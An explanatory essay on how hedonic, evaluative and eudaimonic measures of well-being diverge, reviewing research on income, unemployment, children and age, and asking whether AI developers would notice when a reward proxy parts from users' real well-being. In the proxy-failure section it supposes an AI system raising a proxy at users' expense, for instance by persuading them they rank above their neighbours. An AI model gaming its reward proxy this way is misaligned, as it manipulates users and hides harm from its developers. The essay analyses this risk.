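# When measures of human well-being diverge, and whether AI developers would notice

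## Three ways to measure how well a life is going

Well-being means how well a person's life is going for that person. Psychologists, economists and statistical offices measure it mostly by asking people three kinds of questions. A hedonic measure records how pleasant or unpleasant someone's feelings are, in the moment or over a recent period. An evaluative measure records someone's overall judgment of their life. A eudaimonic measure (from *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's term for the highest human good) records meaning, purpose, growth, autonomy, competence and other aspects of living and functioning well. People who score high on one kind usually score high on the others. When the scores diverge, an institution that wants to improve lives, or a company that trains an AI system to be good for its users, has to decide which of them it is trying to raise.

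A hypothetical man with a four-month-old daughter slept five hours last night, waking twice. An interviewer asks how much of yesterday he felt various things, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time). He gives 6 for happy, 6 for joyful, 3 for calm and 7 for smiling or laughing, then 10 for tired, 7 for stressed, 6 for worried, 3 for angry and 2 for sad. The pleasant answers average 5.5 and the unpleasant ones 5.6, so by this measure he had a very slightly bad day. But when the interviewer asks how satisfied he is with his life, he answers 8, and when asked whether the things he does are worthwhile, he answers 10.

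The man is imaginary, but the questions come from *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), in which the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, recommends survey wordings to national statistical offices. A statistician who followed its advice would record him as having a negative balance of feelings, high life satisfaction, and a sense of worth at or near the top of the scale.

### The instruments

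The most direct hedonic instrument is experience sampling, which prompts people by phone at random moments to report how they feel. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, collected 1.7 million answers from 33,391 employed American adults to the question "How do you feel right now?", on a scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Researchers often regard momentary methods as the gold standard because they don't rely on memory, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring Experienced Well-Being* (2013). But taking part is a nuisance, and people may ignore the prompt during a fight with their spouse or a child's first steps, which are moments researchers want to capture.

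The day reconstruction method measures much the same thing a day later. Participants recall the previous day's activities and rate how they felt during each one. A sample item from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reads "Indicate to what extent you felt happy during specific activities", with answers from 0 to 6. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004) introduced the method in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*. The reports they collected from 909 employed women corresponded closely to established results from experience sampling.

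An even cheaper method is to ask people about yesterday as a whole and subtract the average rating of their unpleasant feelings from that of their pleasant ones, as with the new father. Psychologists call feelings "affect" and the result of this subtraction "affect balance", which runs from −10 to +10 on the OECD's scales. This method is somewhat less accurate. The National Research Council puts the correlation between whole-day ratings and the reconstructed day at around 0.7, and it warns that people will almost certainly rate a day that ends well above an equally pleasant day that ends badly. A single day is also a poor guide to how a person usually feels. In a study the council cites, 30 to 50 percent of the variation in daily feelings came from differences between days, and the OECD advises against using its module in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people.

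Evaluative measures have people judge how well their lives are going. The best known is the Cantril ladder, which the polling company Gallup uses to survey more than 100,000 people a year and the World Happiness Report uses to rank countries. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, "the best possible life for you", and choose the step they are on. The Satisfaction With Life Scale has five items instead of one. *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* (Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2021) used a newer scale that correlates highly with it, in which people rate their agreement with statements such as "I like how my life is going". Agreeing with some of the other statements, such as "If I could live my life over, I would change many things", lowers the score.

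The World Happiness Report ranks by evaluations, arguing that they reflect the circumstances of a life as a whole, while the events of the day explain emotions well. The OECD similarly recommends that a survey with room for only one question ask about life satisfaction. Both choices are sensible for comparing populations, but they don't settle what is good for the father at four in the morning.

Eudaimonic measures are the least settled. *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* (Martela and Ryan, 2023) cites a count of at least 45 ways of conceptualizing eudaimonia. The UK's statistics office uses the shortest measure, a single item on whether "the things you do in your life are worthwhile". The psychologist Carol Ryff's six scales are among the longest-established. They cover self-acceptance, positive relations with others,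 autonomy, environmental mastery (roughly, coping well with one's surroundings), purpose in life and personal growth. A sample item for purpose is "I have a sense of direction and purpose in life" (Ryff, Boylan and Kirsch, 2021, *Eudaimonic and Hedonic Well-Being*).

A third approach measures how well people's needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (caring relationships that run both ways) are being met. Self-determination theory holds that people everywhere have these needs. The OECD's eudaimonic questions include near equivalents for the first two, such as "Most days I get a sense of accomplishment from what I do". Martela and Ryan want national surveys to measure these needs because the theory supplies a rule for choosing what to measure. They also point out that researchers have been using the same word for the judgment that one's life has meaning and the fact of functioning well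 in it. The father might well score differently on the two, because he finds his days completely worthwhile but has little control over how he spends them while caring for a baby.

There are two objections to trusting these instruments fully. The first is that they may be less separate from mood than their names suggest. One of Ryff's items for environmental mastery, scored in reverse, is "The demands of everyday life often get me down", which respondents could easily read as a question about feelings. Margolis and colleagues note that some thinkers find her scales too reliant on self-rated subjective states, and researchers dispute whether hedonic and eudaimonic scales measure one thing or two. The second objection is that eudaimonic criteria let experts define well-being, whereas the older measures let people speak for themselves. Ryan and Deci (2001), in *On Happiness and Human Potentials*,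 report that the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues made this objection in reply to Ryff and a colleague, who had called measures of happiness and satisfaction fallible guides to healthy living. It is a strong objection to any list that researchers draw up in advance, but a much weaker one to the worthwhile item, since each respondent decides what counts as worthwhile.

Many psychologists, including Ryan and Deci, classify life satisfaction as "hedonic". Ryff and colleagues list life satisfaction, positive affect and negative affect as the components of hedonic well-being. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) keeps life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia separate, and from here on "hedonic" likewise refers only to feelings. The broader usage would put the father's bad day and his 8 out of 10 in the same category and hide the difference between them.

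### Theories, constructs and questionnaires

Theories of well-being, constructs and questionnaires are distinct, though people who argue about happiness often confuse theories with questionnaires. A theory of well-being is a claim about what is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means to something else. A construct is the quantity a researcher sets out to measure, such as purpose in life. A questionnaire is a list of items whose answers should track the construct.

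Margolis and colleagues sort the theories into five groups:

- **Hedonism:** only pleasant and unpleasant states matter in themselves.
- **Life-satisfaction theory:** what matters is being (authentically) satisfied with one's life as a whole.
- **Desire theory:** a life goes well to the extent that the person's particular desires, goals or values come true.
- **Eudaimonist theory:** well-being is flourishing as a human being, through goods such as friendship, virtue and creativity.
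- **Other objective-list theories:** the list has different goods on it, such as wealth, fame, long life or having children.

Philosophers usually count eudaimonist theories as objective-list theories too, because both hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not the person feels or thinks so.

The theories and the instruments don't match one to one. A hedonist may use a life-satisfaction question because it is easy to ask and tends to go along with pleasant feelings. Someone who believes in an objective list can put pleasure on it. Desire theory had hardly any instruments of its own, so Margolis and colleagues made one. They asked 252 people to write down the six most important things they wanted in life and to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they were fulfilling each. Among those who came back two weeks later, the first and second scores correlated at 0.78, which is respectable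 for such a short questionnaire. But the ratings record what people believe about their desires, while on many versions of the theory well-being depends on whether those desires have actually come true. A man who wants a faithful partner and wrongly thinks he has one would rate that desire a 7, even though it is unfulfilled.

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a questionnaire's scores reflect what it is meant to measure. They test it by checking, for example, whether different ways of measuring the same thing agree, and whether scores rise and fall with the things that should affect them. Well-being questionnaires do reasonably well on such tests. The review chapter *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* concludes that measures of satisfaction and affect generally have quite good properties, though questions remain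 about how people arrive at their answers. That conclusion concerns surveys in which nobody is trying to raise the score, and it may not hold when a capable AI system is trying to do so.

### How a chatbot gets from training to release

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge collection of writing. Its developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on a reward signal, a score that makes some responses more likely and others less. The score may come from people who compare two answers and choose the better one, or from a second model trained to predict their choices. It may also come from a model that grades answers against written principles, from an automatic check such as whether code runs, or from users' clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Over many rounds, the model shifts toward responses that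 score highly. Each of these scores is a proxy, a quantity that developers optimize in place of something harder to measure. None of them measures anyone's well-being, though any of them might rise and fall with it.

Developers then evaluate the model. They run it on fixed sets of test questions, pay people to provoke it into misbehaving, read samples of its conversations and let their own staff use it. They may also run an A/B test, which gives the new version to some users at random and compares their behavior with that of the others. If the results look good, the company releases the model to everyone. "During development" means everything up to this general release, including A/B tests. The release is a useful cutoff because it can turn a mistake that affects a small share of users into one that affects all of them. The cutoff is somewhat artificial, since companies keep monitoring and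 adjusting a model after release and use what they learn in the next one.

### What would have to differ, and who could see it

Let P be the proxy and T be what the developers wanted the system to promote. For example, P might be how pleasant users feel at the end of a conversation, and T how much purpose they have in their lives. Let *s* be optimization strength, meaning how thoroughly the system searches for ways to raise P, given its ability, its training and its range of possible actions. Let *a(s)* be what the system does at that strength. As *s* grows, P(*a(s)*) should rise because the search aims to raise it, but T(*a(s)*) is not guaranteed to. T might rise alongside P the whole way, rise more slowly than it could have, or rise until a turning point *s\**, called proxy failure, and then fall while P keeps rising.

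The developers cannot observe T directly. They see only certain measurements, such as ratings, the length of conversations, scores on test questions and perhaps a survey. If P and T recommend different things, would any of these measurements reveal it at the strengths the system reaches before release?

It could do so in two ways. One is that T falls while somebody is measuring T, or something close to it. This requires the system to pass *s\** while still in development. The other is a separating case, where different actions score best on P and on T, so the system's choice shows which one it follows. Separating cases can occur while T is still rising, so they can give earlier warning. Suppose the father asks a chatbot for help with his week. "Let your partner take the early feed and go back to sleep" is good advice by all three kinds of measure, so it doesn't show which of them shaped the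 answer. Advice on whether to hire a sitter for every evening could reveal more, because a sitter would probably make his evenings more pleasant, but he might come to find them less worthwhile.

A proxy P can miss its target T for two reasons, which call for different checks. One is that P may measure a different construct, as when P is about feelings and T is purpose. Better instruments don't close this gap, because even with a perfect minute-by-minute record of the father's feelings, an observer would still have to ask him whether he finds his life worthwhile.

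Or P may measure the right construct badly. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, showed how this can happen with one of the most widely used evaluative measures. They randomly gave 1,581 British adults different versions of the question and asked what the top of the scale meant to them. With the standard ladder, 17.3 percent of the words people used were about power or money. Removing the ladder image lowered that share by 6 percentage points, and removing both the image and the words "bottom" and "top" lowered it by 10.3. Fewer than a third of those who saw the standard version wanted to be on the top step, although it stands for the best possible life for them. The ladder is still informative, since most of the words were about other things and its scores correlate at about 0.75 with answers to a plain life-satisfaction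 question. But a system that set out to raise ladder scores could do so without improving people's lives, for instance by persuading them that they rank above their neighbors.

Asking for the same judgment in different words can expose a gap of this second kind, which is how Nilsson and colleagues found theirs, but it can't expose the first kind. Ten well-made mood scales will give similar results for the father's day, and all ten will leave out his sense of purpose. A thumbs-up button has both gaps, because it only roughly measures whether a user liked an answer, and liking an answer is quite different from having a life that goes well.

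## Where the measures disagree about money, work, children and age

When two measures disagree, it is hard to tell from the scores alone whether they measure different things or one of them measures poorly. Finding out can take years, as it did in research on income. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that, above a certain income, richer Americans rated their lives more highly but did not feel any better. Thirteen years later Kahneman co-wrote a paper that traced much of this result to questions that could barely distinguish contented people from delighted ones.

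Nearly all the studies in this field compare people whose incomes, jobs and children were not randomly assigned. The difference in well-being between rich and poor people is therefore not the same as the effect a raise would have on either group. Changes that happen by chance, such as lottery wins, are a better guide to that effect.

### Income

Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of 1,000 Americans a day in 2008 and 2009. Their evaluative measure was the Cantril ladder. Their hedonic measures came from yes-or-no questions about whether the person had felt a given emotion for much of the previous day. They averaged happiness, enjoyment and frequent smiling into "positive affect", averaged worry and sadness into "blue affect", and kept stress separate.

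Kahneman and Deaton compared all of these measures with the logarithm of household income, a scale on which going from $30,000 to $60,000 counts the same as going from $60,000 to $120,000. Ladder scores rose across the whole income range. People with $90,000 to $120,000 scored 0.23 of a step higher than people with $60,000 to $90,000, and those with more than $120,000 scored another 0.23 of a step higher. Feelings, however, levelled off. Between the $60,000–$90,000 bracket and the next one up, positive affect rose by 0.8 percentage points and blue affect fell by 1.3. Above $120,000 neither changed by even half a point, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance, even with more than 110,000 people in the top two brackets. Stress had stopped falling at roughly $60,000. They concluded that high income "buys life satisfaction but not happiness", and their estimate of where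 happiness stops rising, $75,000, became famous.

Killingsworth, who used phone prompts to ask people how they felt at that moment, found no such plateau. He measured life satisfaction and momentary feelings on the same sort of sliding scale, which removes one reason for the two to differ, and both rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income. The slope for feelings was 0.109 for incomes up to $80,000 and 0.110 above that. He attributed the earlier plateau to yes-or-no questions, which can't record any further improvement once someone gives the best possible answer. In the two studies that had found a plateau, even the poorest people gave that answer over 70 percent of the time when asked about positive feelings. On his own scale, only 5.5 percent of answers were at the top.

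His participants were employed adults who chose to join, not a random sample, so they may not be representative. He replies that their incomes closely match the census, that their life satisfaction follows the same curve as in representative surveys, and that a biased sample would be unlikely to produce such a straight line. These points are persuasive about the shape of the line but less so about how steep it is, and they don't cover people without jobs.

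Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why their results differed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. Deaton did not take part. In Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), *Income and emotional well-being*, they reanalysed the phone data, looking at unhappy and happy people separately instead of averaging everyone at each income. The plateau appeared only among the least happy people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope was 1.90 up to $100,000 and 0.34 above it, which is statistically flat. At the 30th percentile it hardly changed (1.33 below $100,000 and 1.21 above), and at the 85th happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below. The three suggest that the misery that remains at high incomes is a kind that money doesn't relieve, such as heartbreak, bereavement or clinical depression.

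They also explain how the original study went wrong. Richer respondents had averaged 89 percent of the maximum score for positive affect, so the questions could identify the minority who were unhappy but could not rank everyone else. They compare this with a cognitive test that nearly all healthy elderly people pass, which is good for measuring dementia but useless for measuring intelligence. Kahneman and Deaton had measured unhappiness but called it happiness. The $75,000 figure was also only the midpoint of an income bracket. Their sample was enormous, but a larger one would have reproduced the mistake more precisely, because the flaw was in the questions. A company has the same problem if it surveys millions of users with a question that can't distinguish among the satisfied ones.

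Even without a general threshold, income is more strongly linked to life satisfaction than to momentary feelings. In Killingsworth's data, the logarithm of income correlates at 0.17 with life satisfaction and at 0.09 with momentary feelings, which corresponds to about 3 percent of the variation in life satisfaction and less than 1 percent of the variation in feelings. Random noise probably does not explain the lower figure, since there are about fifty reports of feelings per participant. Both links are weak. Killingsworth and colleagues found a gap in median happiness of about five points out of 100 between households on $15,000 and households on $250,000. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache.

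Other surveys suggest that the link between income and feelings may be even weaker. In *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness*, Kudrna and Kushlev (2022) reanalyzed diaries in which 33,976 Americans rated their happiness from 0 to 6 during three randomly chosen activities of the previous day. They found no overall relationship between happiness and income, with or without adjusting for factors such as health and employment, and they found the same in German diaries. Americans with incomes of $35,000 to $40,000 were 0.16 points happier than those with $150,000 or more, but this difference deserves little weight because the sixteen income brackets allow many pairwise comparisons. The overall null result deserves more weight because a lack of room on the scale can't explain it. Participants had seven ratings to choose from, and their average was well below the top.

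*Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* similarly reports that income is strongly and positively related to evaluative measures but hardly related to measures of experience. Of the hedonic scales it compares, only Gallup's showed even a marginal link with income. If the link were weak because of Gallup's questions, one would expect the other scales to show a stronger one.

Survey respondents may also misreport what they earn. Schöllgen, Kersten and Rose (2019), in *Income Trajectories and Subjective Well-Being*, avoided this by matching a survey of 3,364 German employees to official records of their incomes over 13 years. Income again had stronger and more consistent links with life satisfaction than with affect balance over the previous four weeks. People who had lived on state benefits scored worse on both measures. On a life satisfaction scale with a maximum of 35, the estimated gap between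 men who had drawn all their income from benefits and men who had drawn none was about 15 points, and for women it was almost 10. Few participants had come close to drawing all their income from benefits, so these figures are mostly extrapolation.

The evidence supports a modest version of the 2010 claim. Income is more closely related to how people judge their lives than to how they feel, and researchers disagree about whether its relationship to feelings is weak or absent. They also disagree about whether people's judgments of their lives eventually level off as income rises. Kudrna and Kushlev note that researchers have reached opposite conclusions on this second question by fitting different curves to the same worldwide Gallup data.

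Eudaimonic measures are almost absent from this literature. The closest is Killingsworth's question about how much people felt in control of their lives, which resembles the mastery and autonomy items on eudaimonic scales. Adjusting for the answers removed 74 percent of the association between income and momentary feelings. Perhaps money makes people feel better mainly by giving them more control over their lives. But a good mood might also make people feel more in control, and the question does not measure whether richer people find their lives worthwhile.

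### Rich and poor countries

Income used to appear more closely tied to life satisfaction than to emotion, and the gap was much wider in comparisons between countries than between individuals. In Gallup's worldwide data for 2005 to 2011, analyzed by Ed Diener and colleagues, national income per person correlated at 0.78 with life satisfaction, at 0.29 with positive affect and at −0.04 with negative affect. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026), who review this work in *Economic development and emotional well-being*, suspect that the questions about emotion were at fault. Like the American survey, the worldwide one asks for yes-or-no answers about yesterday. How much people laugh or smile depends on local custom, anger is sometimes useful, and one day's answers can reflect a public holiday or terrible news.

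Their own study uses the European Social Survey, with 177,948 respondents in 33 countries and four rounds between 2006 and 2023. Respondents reported how often in the past week they were happy, enjoyed life, felt sad and felt depressed, on a four-point scale from almost never to almost always. People in richer European countries tend to feel better and also judge their lives better. National income correlates at 0.85 with the emotional score and at 0.75 with life satisfaction.

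On scales from 0 to 10, a country twice as rich as another scores about 0.93 points higher on life satisfaction and 0.61 higher on feelings. Feelings can still correlate more closely with income, despite this smaller difference, because European countries differ less in how their people feel than in how satisfied they are. Both scores also tended to be higher when a country was richer than its own average. In Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, though, at least some of these correlations over time were close to zero or negative.

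This is good evidence that the old contrast was too stark, but it doesn't show that bad questions caused it, because Fors Connolly and colleagues changed both the questions and the countries. Gallup's poll covers countries from subsistence economies to the richest in the world, while the European survey covers a far narrower range. Asking the same people both sets of questions would separate the two explanations. The opposite error is also possible. Killingsworth warns that when people sum up how they have felt over a period, they make a judgment much like the one behind a life-satisfaction score, which could make feelings look more like evaluations than they are. Fors Connolly and colleagues think this worry is overstated, partly because reports from single moments are unreliable and so correlate weakly with everything.

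The two measures still diverged over time: after adjustment for national income, Europeans felt better in 2012 and 2014 than in 2006 or 2023, but their life satisfaction did not detectably change. According to the study, the aftermath of the pandemic and the inflation of 2022 and 2023 may explain the low emotional scores in 2023. The study did not measure purpose, so it cannot show whether people in richer countries have more or less of it.

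### Work

The measures disagree more about unemployment than about income. For *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009) interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and around Magdeburg. On a scale from 0 to 10, the employees rated their satisfaction with life at 7.1 on average and the unemployed at 4.6, a gap that few circumstances in this literature match.

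Each person also reconstructed the previous day, rating four pleasant and four unpleasant feelings during every activity. The researchers worked out the affect balance of each activity, which they call net affect, and weighted it by how long the activity lasted:

*A* = Σ *h*ⱼ*A*ⱼ

Here *A*ⱼ is net affect during activity *j*, *h*ⱼ is the share of the waking day the person spent on it, and *A* is the score for the whole day. *A* averaged 4.23 for the employees and 4.24 for the unemployed people.

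Two differences had cancelled out. The unemployed felt worse during almost every activity. Their net affect while watching television, for instance, was 4.4, compared with 5.3 for the employees. Knabe and colleagues call this the saddening effect, and estimate that it would lower an employee's net affect over the day by 0.45 points if their schedule stayed the same. But the employees spent almost six hours of the average day working, and work had the lowest net affect of anything they did (2.7). The unemployed spent that time sleeping later, seeing friends, watching television and doing housework, and this change of schedule raised net affect by 0.46 points. On Sundays, when few of the employees had to work, they felt better than the unemployed.

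The sample is the study's main weakness. Interviewers approached unemployed people in the local employment offices, and only about 15 percent agreed to take part. People having an awful day may well have declined. The employees were on average six years older, and 55 percent had degrees, compared with 14 percent of the unemployed. The study also left out people who had lost their jobs recently, who might not have got used to being unemployed yet.

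Similar diaries from elsewhere mostly support the result, though not always for the same reason. In *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being*, Hoang and Knabe (2021) found no clear sign of a saddening effect in a representative British survey from 2014 and 2015. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they report that employed people in Britain enjoy their days less on average than unemployed people do, simply because they have to spend so much time at work. But in one American diary study, the unemployed were sadder and more often in pain than everyone else, though about as happy, stressed and tired.

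*The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective, and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* (Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues, 2022) cites a more serious challenge, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of studies that followed people over time. On average, unemployment lowered evaluative scores by 0.43 standard deviations (SD, the usual spread of scores), and its average effect on feelings did not differ significantly from that. These averages suggest that the measures might not diverge at all, but the effects on feelings ranged from a fall of 1.09 SD to a rise of 0.66, too widely for the average to summarize them well. Lawes and colleagues attribute this range to differences in who took part and in how the researchers measured feelings. They conclude that studies less dependent on memory do not confirm that unemployment makes people feel worse.

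Their own study is unusual in covering all three kinds of measure. They surveyed German jobseekers every month, starting while the jobseekers were still employed but at high risk of losing their jobs, and sampled their feelings by phone. Among people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs or plant closures, life satisfaction fell between the last month of work and the first month without it, but feelings and eudaimonic scores did not change. Scores generally stayed stable over the following months. The result is limited because these people had seen the job loss coming, so any of the scores could have fallen somewhat before the job ended.

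This result is still slightly puzzling, because people seem to find work meaningful. Lawes and colleagues cite diary studies by White and Dolan (2009) and by Wolf and colleagues (2019) in which people found work more meaningful than many other activities, even when it wasn't pleasant. They also cite a large British phone study in which people were about 8 percentage points less happy at work than when doing other things. Someone who loses a job should therefore gain pleasant hours and lose meaningful ones. People's answers to eudaimonic questions about life in general may change slowly, or hardly at all, with what they do in a particular week. Or people who lose their jobs may find something else worthwhile to do.

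By comparison, the fall in life satisfaction is well established. Unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs, which would make unemployment look more harmful than it is, but *Job displacement and subjective well-being* describes German studies that deal with this by following the same people over time and singling out workers whose companies closed. Knabe and colleagues explain the divergence by saying that people get used to unemployment in their daily lives but still want a job, and remember that they don't have one when asked about their life as a whole. Expectations appear to matter a great deal. In earlier German research, unemployed people with good prospects of finding work were more satisfied with their lives than employed people who thought they were about to be fired. Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2025), in *Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related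 changes in subjective well-being*, found that unemployment especially harmed life satisfaction when people expected trouble finding another job.

This makes unemployment a promising case for separating the two proxies. Suppose a man who has been out of work for two years asks an AI system to help him plan the next six months. If the system's proxy is how pleasant his days are, it has little reason to include a job search, which was the most unpleasant activity for unemployed people in the German diaries (a net affect of 0.8). If its proxy is his life satisfaction, it should put finding a job near the top of the plan.

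### Children

Research on parents partly supports the new father's combination of a bad day and a worthwhile life, but all of it is weaker than the evidence on income or unemployment.

In Kahneman and Deaton's data, American adults with children at home were about as likely as others to report positive feelings, but they were roughly 2 percentage points more likely to report sadness and worry, and roughly 7 points more likely to report stress. They rated their lives nearly the same as others did, lower by less than a tenth of a step on the ladder. These differences are between people who are alike in income, marital status, health and several other respects. The comparison groups parents of newborns with parents of seventeen-year-olds. It also can't show how having a child affects anyone, because people who have children differ from people who don't in ways that a survey won't capture.

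*Well-being balance and lived experiences* reports a more favorable result for parents, who had higher overall well-being, mainly because they had positive experiences more often. Its measure includes the number of different sources of well-being people have and the range of positive feelings they experience, so it would capture pleasures of family life that a question about stress misses.

The German diaries suggest that how satisfied people feel while looking after children depends a good deal on their circumstances. Employees rated their satisfaction during childcare at 7.1 out of 10, slightly below watching television. Unemployed people rated it at 7.9, well above television, and it was the only activity during which they were more satisfied than the employees. Childcare may be more enjoyable for people who haven't just spent the day at work. But only about a fifth of the employees and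 a quarter of the unemployed reported any childcare that day, so each average comes from fewer than a hundred people.

On meaning, Martela and Ryan cite research showing that time spent with children is relatively more rewarding than pleasurable, which fits the father's answers very well. This finding compares an activity's score for reward with its score for pleasure, so it doesn't establish that parents find their lives more worthwhile than childless people do.

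### Age and education

Kahneman and Deaton found that Americans aged 60 and over did better than younger adults on every measure, but the size of their advantage depended on the measure. On the ladder, it was half as large as the advantage associated with high income, defined as at least $4,000 a month. For stress, it was more than six times as large. High income went with about 3 percentage points less stress, so being 60 or over went with something like 19 points less, in a population where 39 percent of people reported stress. *Well-being balance and lived experiences* also found more frequent positive feelings among people in their sixties than in any other age group.

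This is not a reliable forecast of one's own old age. The American comparison holds health constant, so it sets older people against younger people with similar ailments, but most people's health changes as they age. A single cutoff at 60 would miss any dip in middle age. People over 60 in 2008 had also grown up in different conditions from people who were then 30, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the effect of getting older from that of being born earlier. The evidence on life evaluation also conflicts, and one analysis is titled *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it*.

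The measures conflict on education. All else being equal, American college graduates stood about 0.3 of a step higher on the ladder than other people, but they reported noticeably more stress. Their positive feeling, sadness and worry were practically the same. If Gallup had asked only about the ladder or only about yesterday's stress, a degree would have looked either clearly beneficial or harmful, depending on the question.

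Some apparent disagreements between measures of feeling and life evaluation may come from the period each question covers. In the same survey, people reported much less stress on weekends, but their ladder scores barely changed, as expected for a judgment of life as a whole. Headaches and days spent alone also had far larger effects on feelings than on life evaluation. Kahneman and Deaton note that this may exaggerate their importance, because the survey asked about both for the previous day, as it did for feelings. Income and education are lasting circumstances, so they correspond better to a question about life as a whole.

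The table shows whether each measure is higher or lower for people in each circumstance than for people who are not in it. For activities, the comparison is with other ways of spending the time. A dash means that these studies have no good data for that cell.

| Circumstance | Hedonic | Evaluative | Eudaimonic | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | Slightly better, or no different | Better | — | Strong for a closer link with evaluations; disputed for feelings |
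| Living in a richer country | Better within Europe; little difference in older worldwide data | Better | — | Strong for evaluations; moderate for feelings |
| Being unemployed | About the same over a whole day | Much worse | No immediate change after job loss | Strong for evaluations; mixed for feelings; a single study for eudaimonic measures |
| Time spent at work | Worse than most activities | Does not apply | More meaningful than many activities | Good for feelings; moderate for meaning |
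| Having children at home | More stress; positive feelings similar or more frequent | Almost no different | — | Moderate; studies conflict on positive feelings |
| Time spent with children | Middling for employees; better for the unemployed | Does not apply | More rewarding than pleasurable | Weak |
| Being 60 or over | Better, with far less stress | Better in the US; disputed elsewhere | — | Moderate for feelings; weak for evaluations |
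| Having a college degree | More stress, otherwise no different | Better | — | One very large American survey |

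## Strong correlations between people, different responses to change

Most of the gaps over money, work and children are modest, and some psychologists think they are exceptions and that the measures usually agree. In *Reconsidering happiness* (2008), Todd Kashdan, Robert Biswas-Diener and Laura King argued that research had gained little from separating hedonic from eudaimonic well-being. They wrote that psychologists defined eudaimonia in too many ways to measure it consistently, and that people who scored high on one kind of scale generally scored high on the other. They also disliked the suggestion that eudaimonia was a superior kind of happiness. If they are right that the measures hardly differ, it may not matter much which one a developer trains an AI system to raise.

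### The case for a single kind of well-being

Their best evidence comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities, or factors, that could explain why many answers rise and fall together. A researcher might suppose that one factor underlies people's answers about satisfaction, happiness and sadness, and that another underlies their answers about meaning, growth and mastery. The method then estimates the correlation between the two factors, which psychologists call a latent correlation. It is usually higher than the correlation between the raw scores, because a factor contains only what its scales have in common, which excludes the random errors in any one scale.

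David Disabato, Fallon Goodman, Kashdan and two colleagues applied this method to 7,617 people on six continents in *Different types of well-being?*, published in 2016. The latent correlation between hedonic and eudaimonic well-being was 0.96, and it was above 0.90 in each of seven world regions. The two factors also correlated similarly with other things the researchers measured, with an average difference of 0.07 between the correlations.

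Goodman, Disabato and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring well-being*, compared a newer model called PERMA (positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment) with the standard trio of life satisfaction, happiness and few negative emotions. In a sample of 517 American adults recruited online, the latent correlation between the two models was 0.98. Pleasant feelings appear in both models and could have produced a high correlation by themselves, but the correlation was still 0.95 after the researchers removed them from both.

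They also looked for types of people. If the two models measured different kinds of well-being, one group should be satisfied and cheerful but lack meaning, and another should show the opposite pattern. They found only a low group (29 percent of participants), a medium group (52 percent) and a high group (20 percent), and each group's scores were low, medium or high on every measure. Of 24 character strengths, such as bravery, gratitude and humor, none correlated much more closely with one model than with the other. The largest difference between the correlations was 0.07, for self-regulation.

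Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2025) build on such results in *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*, where they propose a general factor of well-being, "h". It is modeled on "g", which intelligence researchers use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They still treat the components of well-being beneath h as distinct. They note that positive feelings and meaning in life often correlate at between 0.38 and 0.54, about as closely as different facets of conscientiousness, such as tidiness and hard work, which are also considered distinct.

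These studies have little bearing on the gap between feelings and evaluations, because they use "hedonic" in the broad sense that includes life satisfaction.

### Replies to the case

Mohsen Joshanloo, a psychologist, thinks the method inflates the correlations. In confirmatory factor analysis, the kind behind the figures of 0.95 and above, researchers decide beforehand which scale belongs to which factor and set all other links to zero. But many scales belong partly to both. Ryff's scale of environmental mastery, for example, overlaps with mood because it includes an item about everyday demands getting people down. The model has no direct link between mastery and the hedonic factor, so it can fit that overlap only by raising the correlation between the hedonic and eudaimonic factors. *Revisiting the Empirical Distinction Between Hedonic and Eudaimonic Aspects of Well-Being* (Joshanloo, 2015)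 recommends an exploratory method that estimates every link. With this method, Joshanloo has found latent correlations between 0.36 and 0.60 among hedonic, psychological and social well-being, and no correlation above 0.71 in Dutch, New Zealand and Iranian samples.

This is a serious criticism, but the exploratory method doesn't fully restore the traditional distinction. When Goodman and colleagues tried it on their own data, the correlation fell only to about 0.85. The two factors were also unexpected, with good relationships grouped with satisfaction and happiness in one, and engagement, meaning and accomplishment in the other. Disabato and colleagues point out a similar pattern in Joshanloo's results, where self-acceptance and environmental mastery went more with satisfaction and mood than with Ryff's other scales. Perhaps the real distinction is between liking oneself and one's life,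 and being engaged in something that matters.

Ryff defends the six scales with more than factor analysis, arguing that two scales can correlate highly and still measure different things if they relate differently to age, education or health, or respond differently to treatment. Among American adults, for example, people whose eudaimonic scores are higher than their hedonic ones tend to be younger, better educated and more open to experience than people with the opposite pattern. That finding fits poorly with Goodman and colleagues' three groups, although their sample of 517 may have been too small to reveal an uncommon type of person. *Bad news indeed for Ryff's six-factor model of well-being* (Springer, Hauser and Freese, 2006) continued a long argument about whether the six scales measure six things. They may well measure fewer, but purpose and mood could still be two different things.

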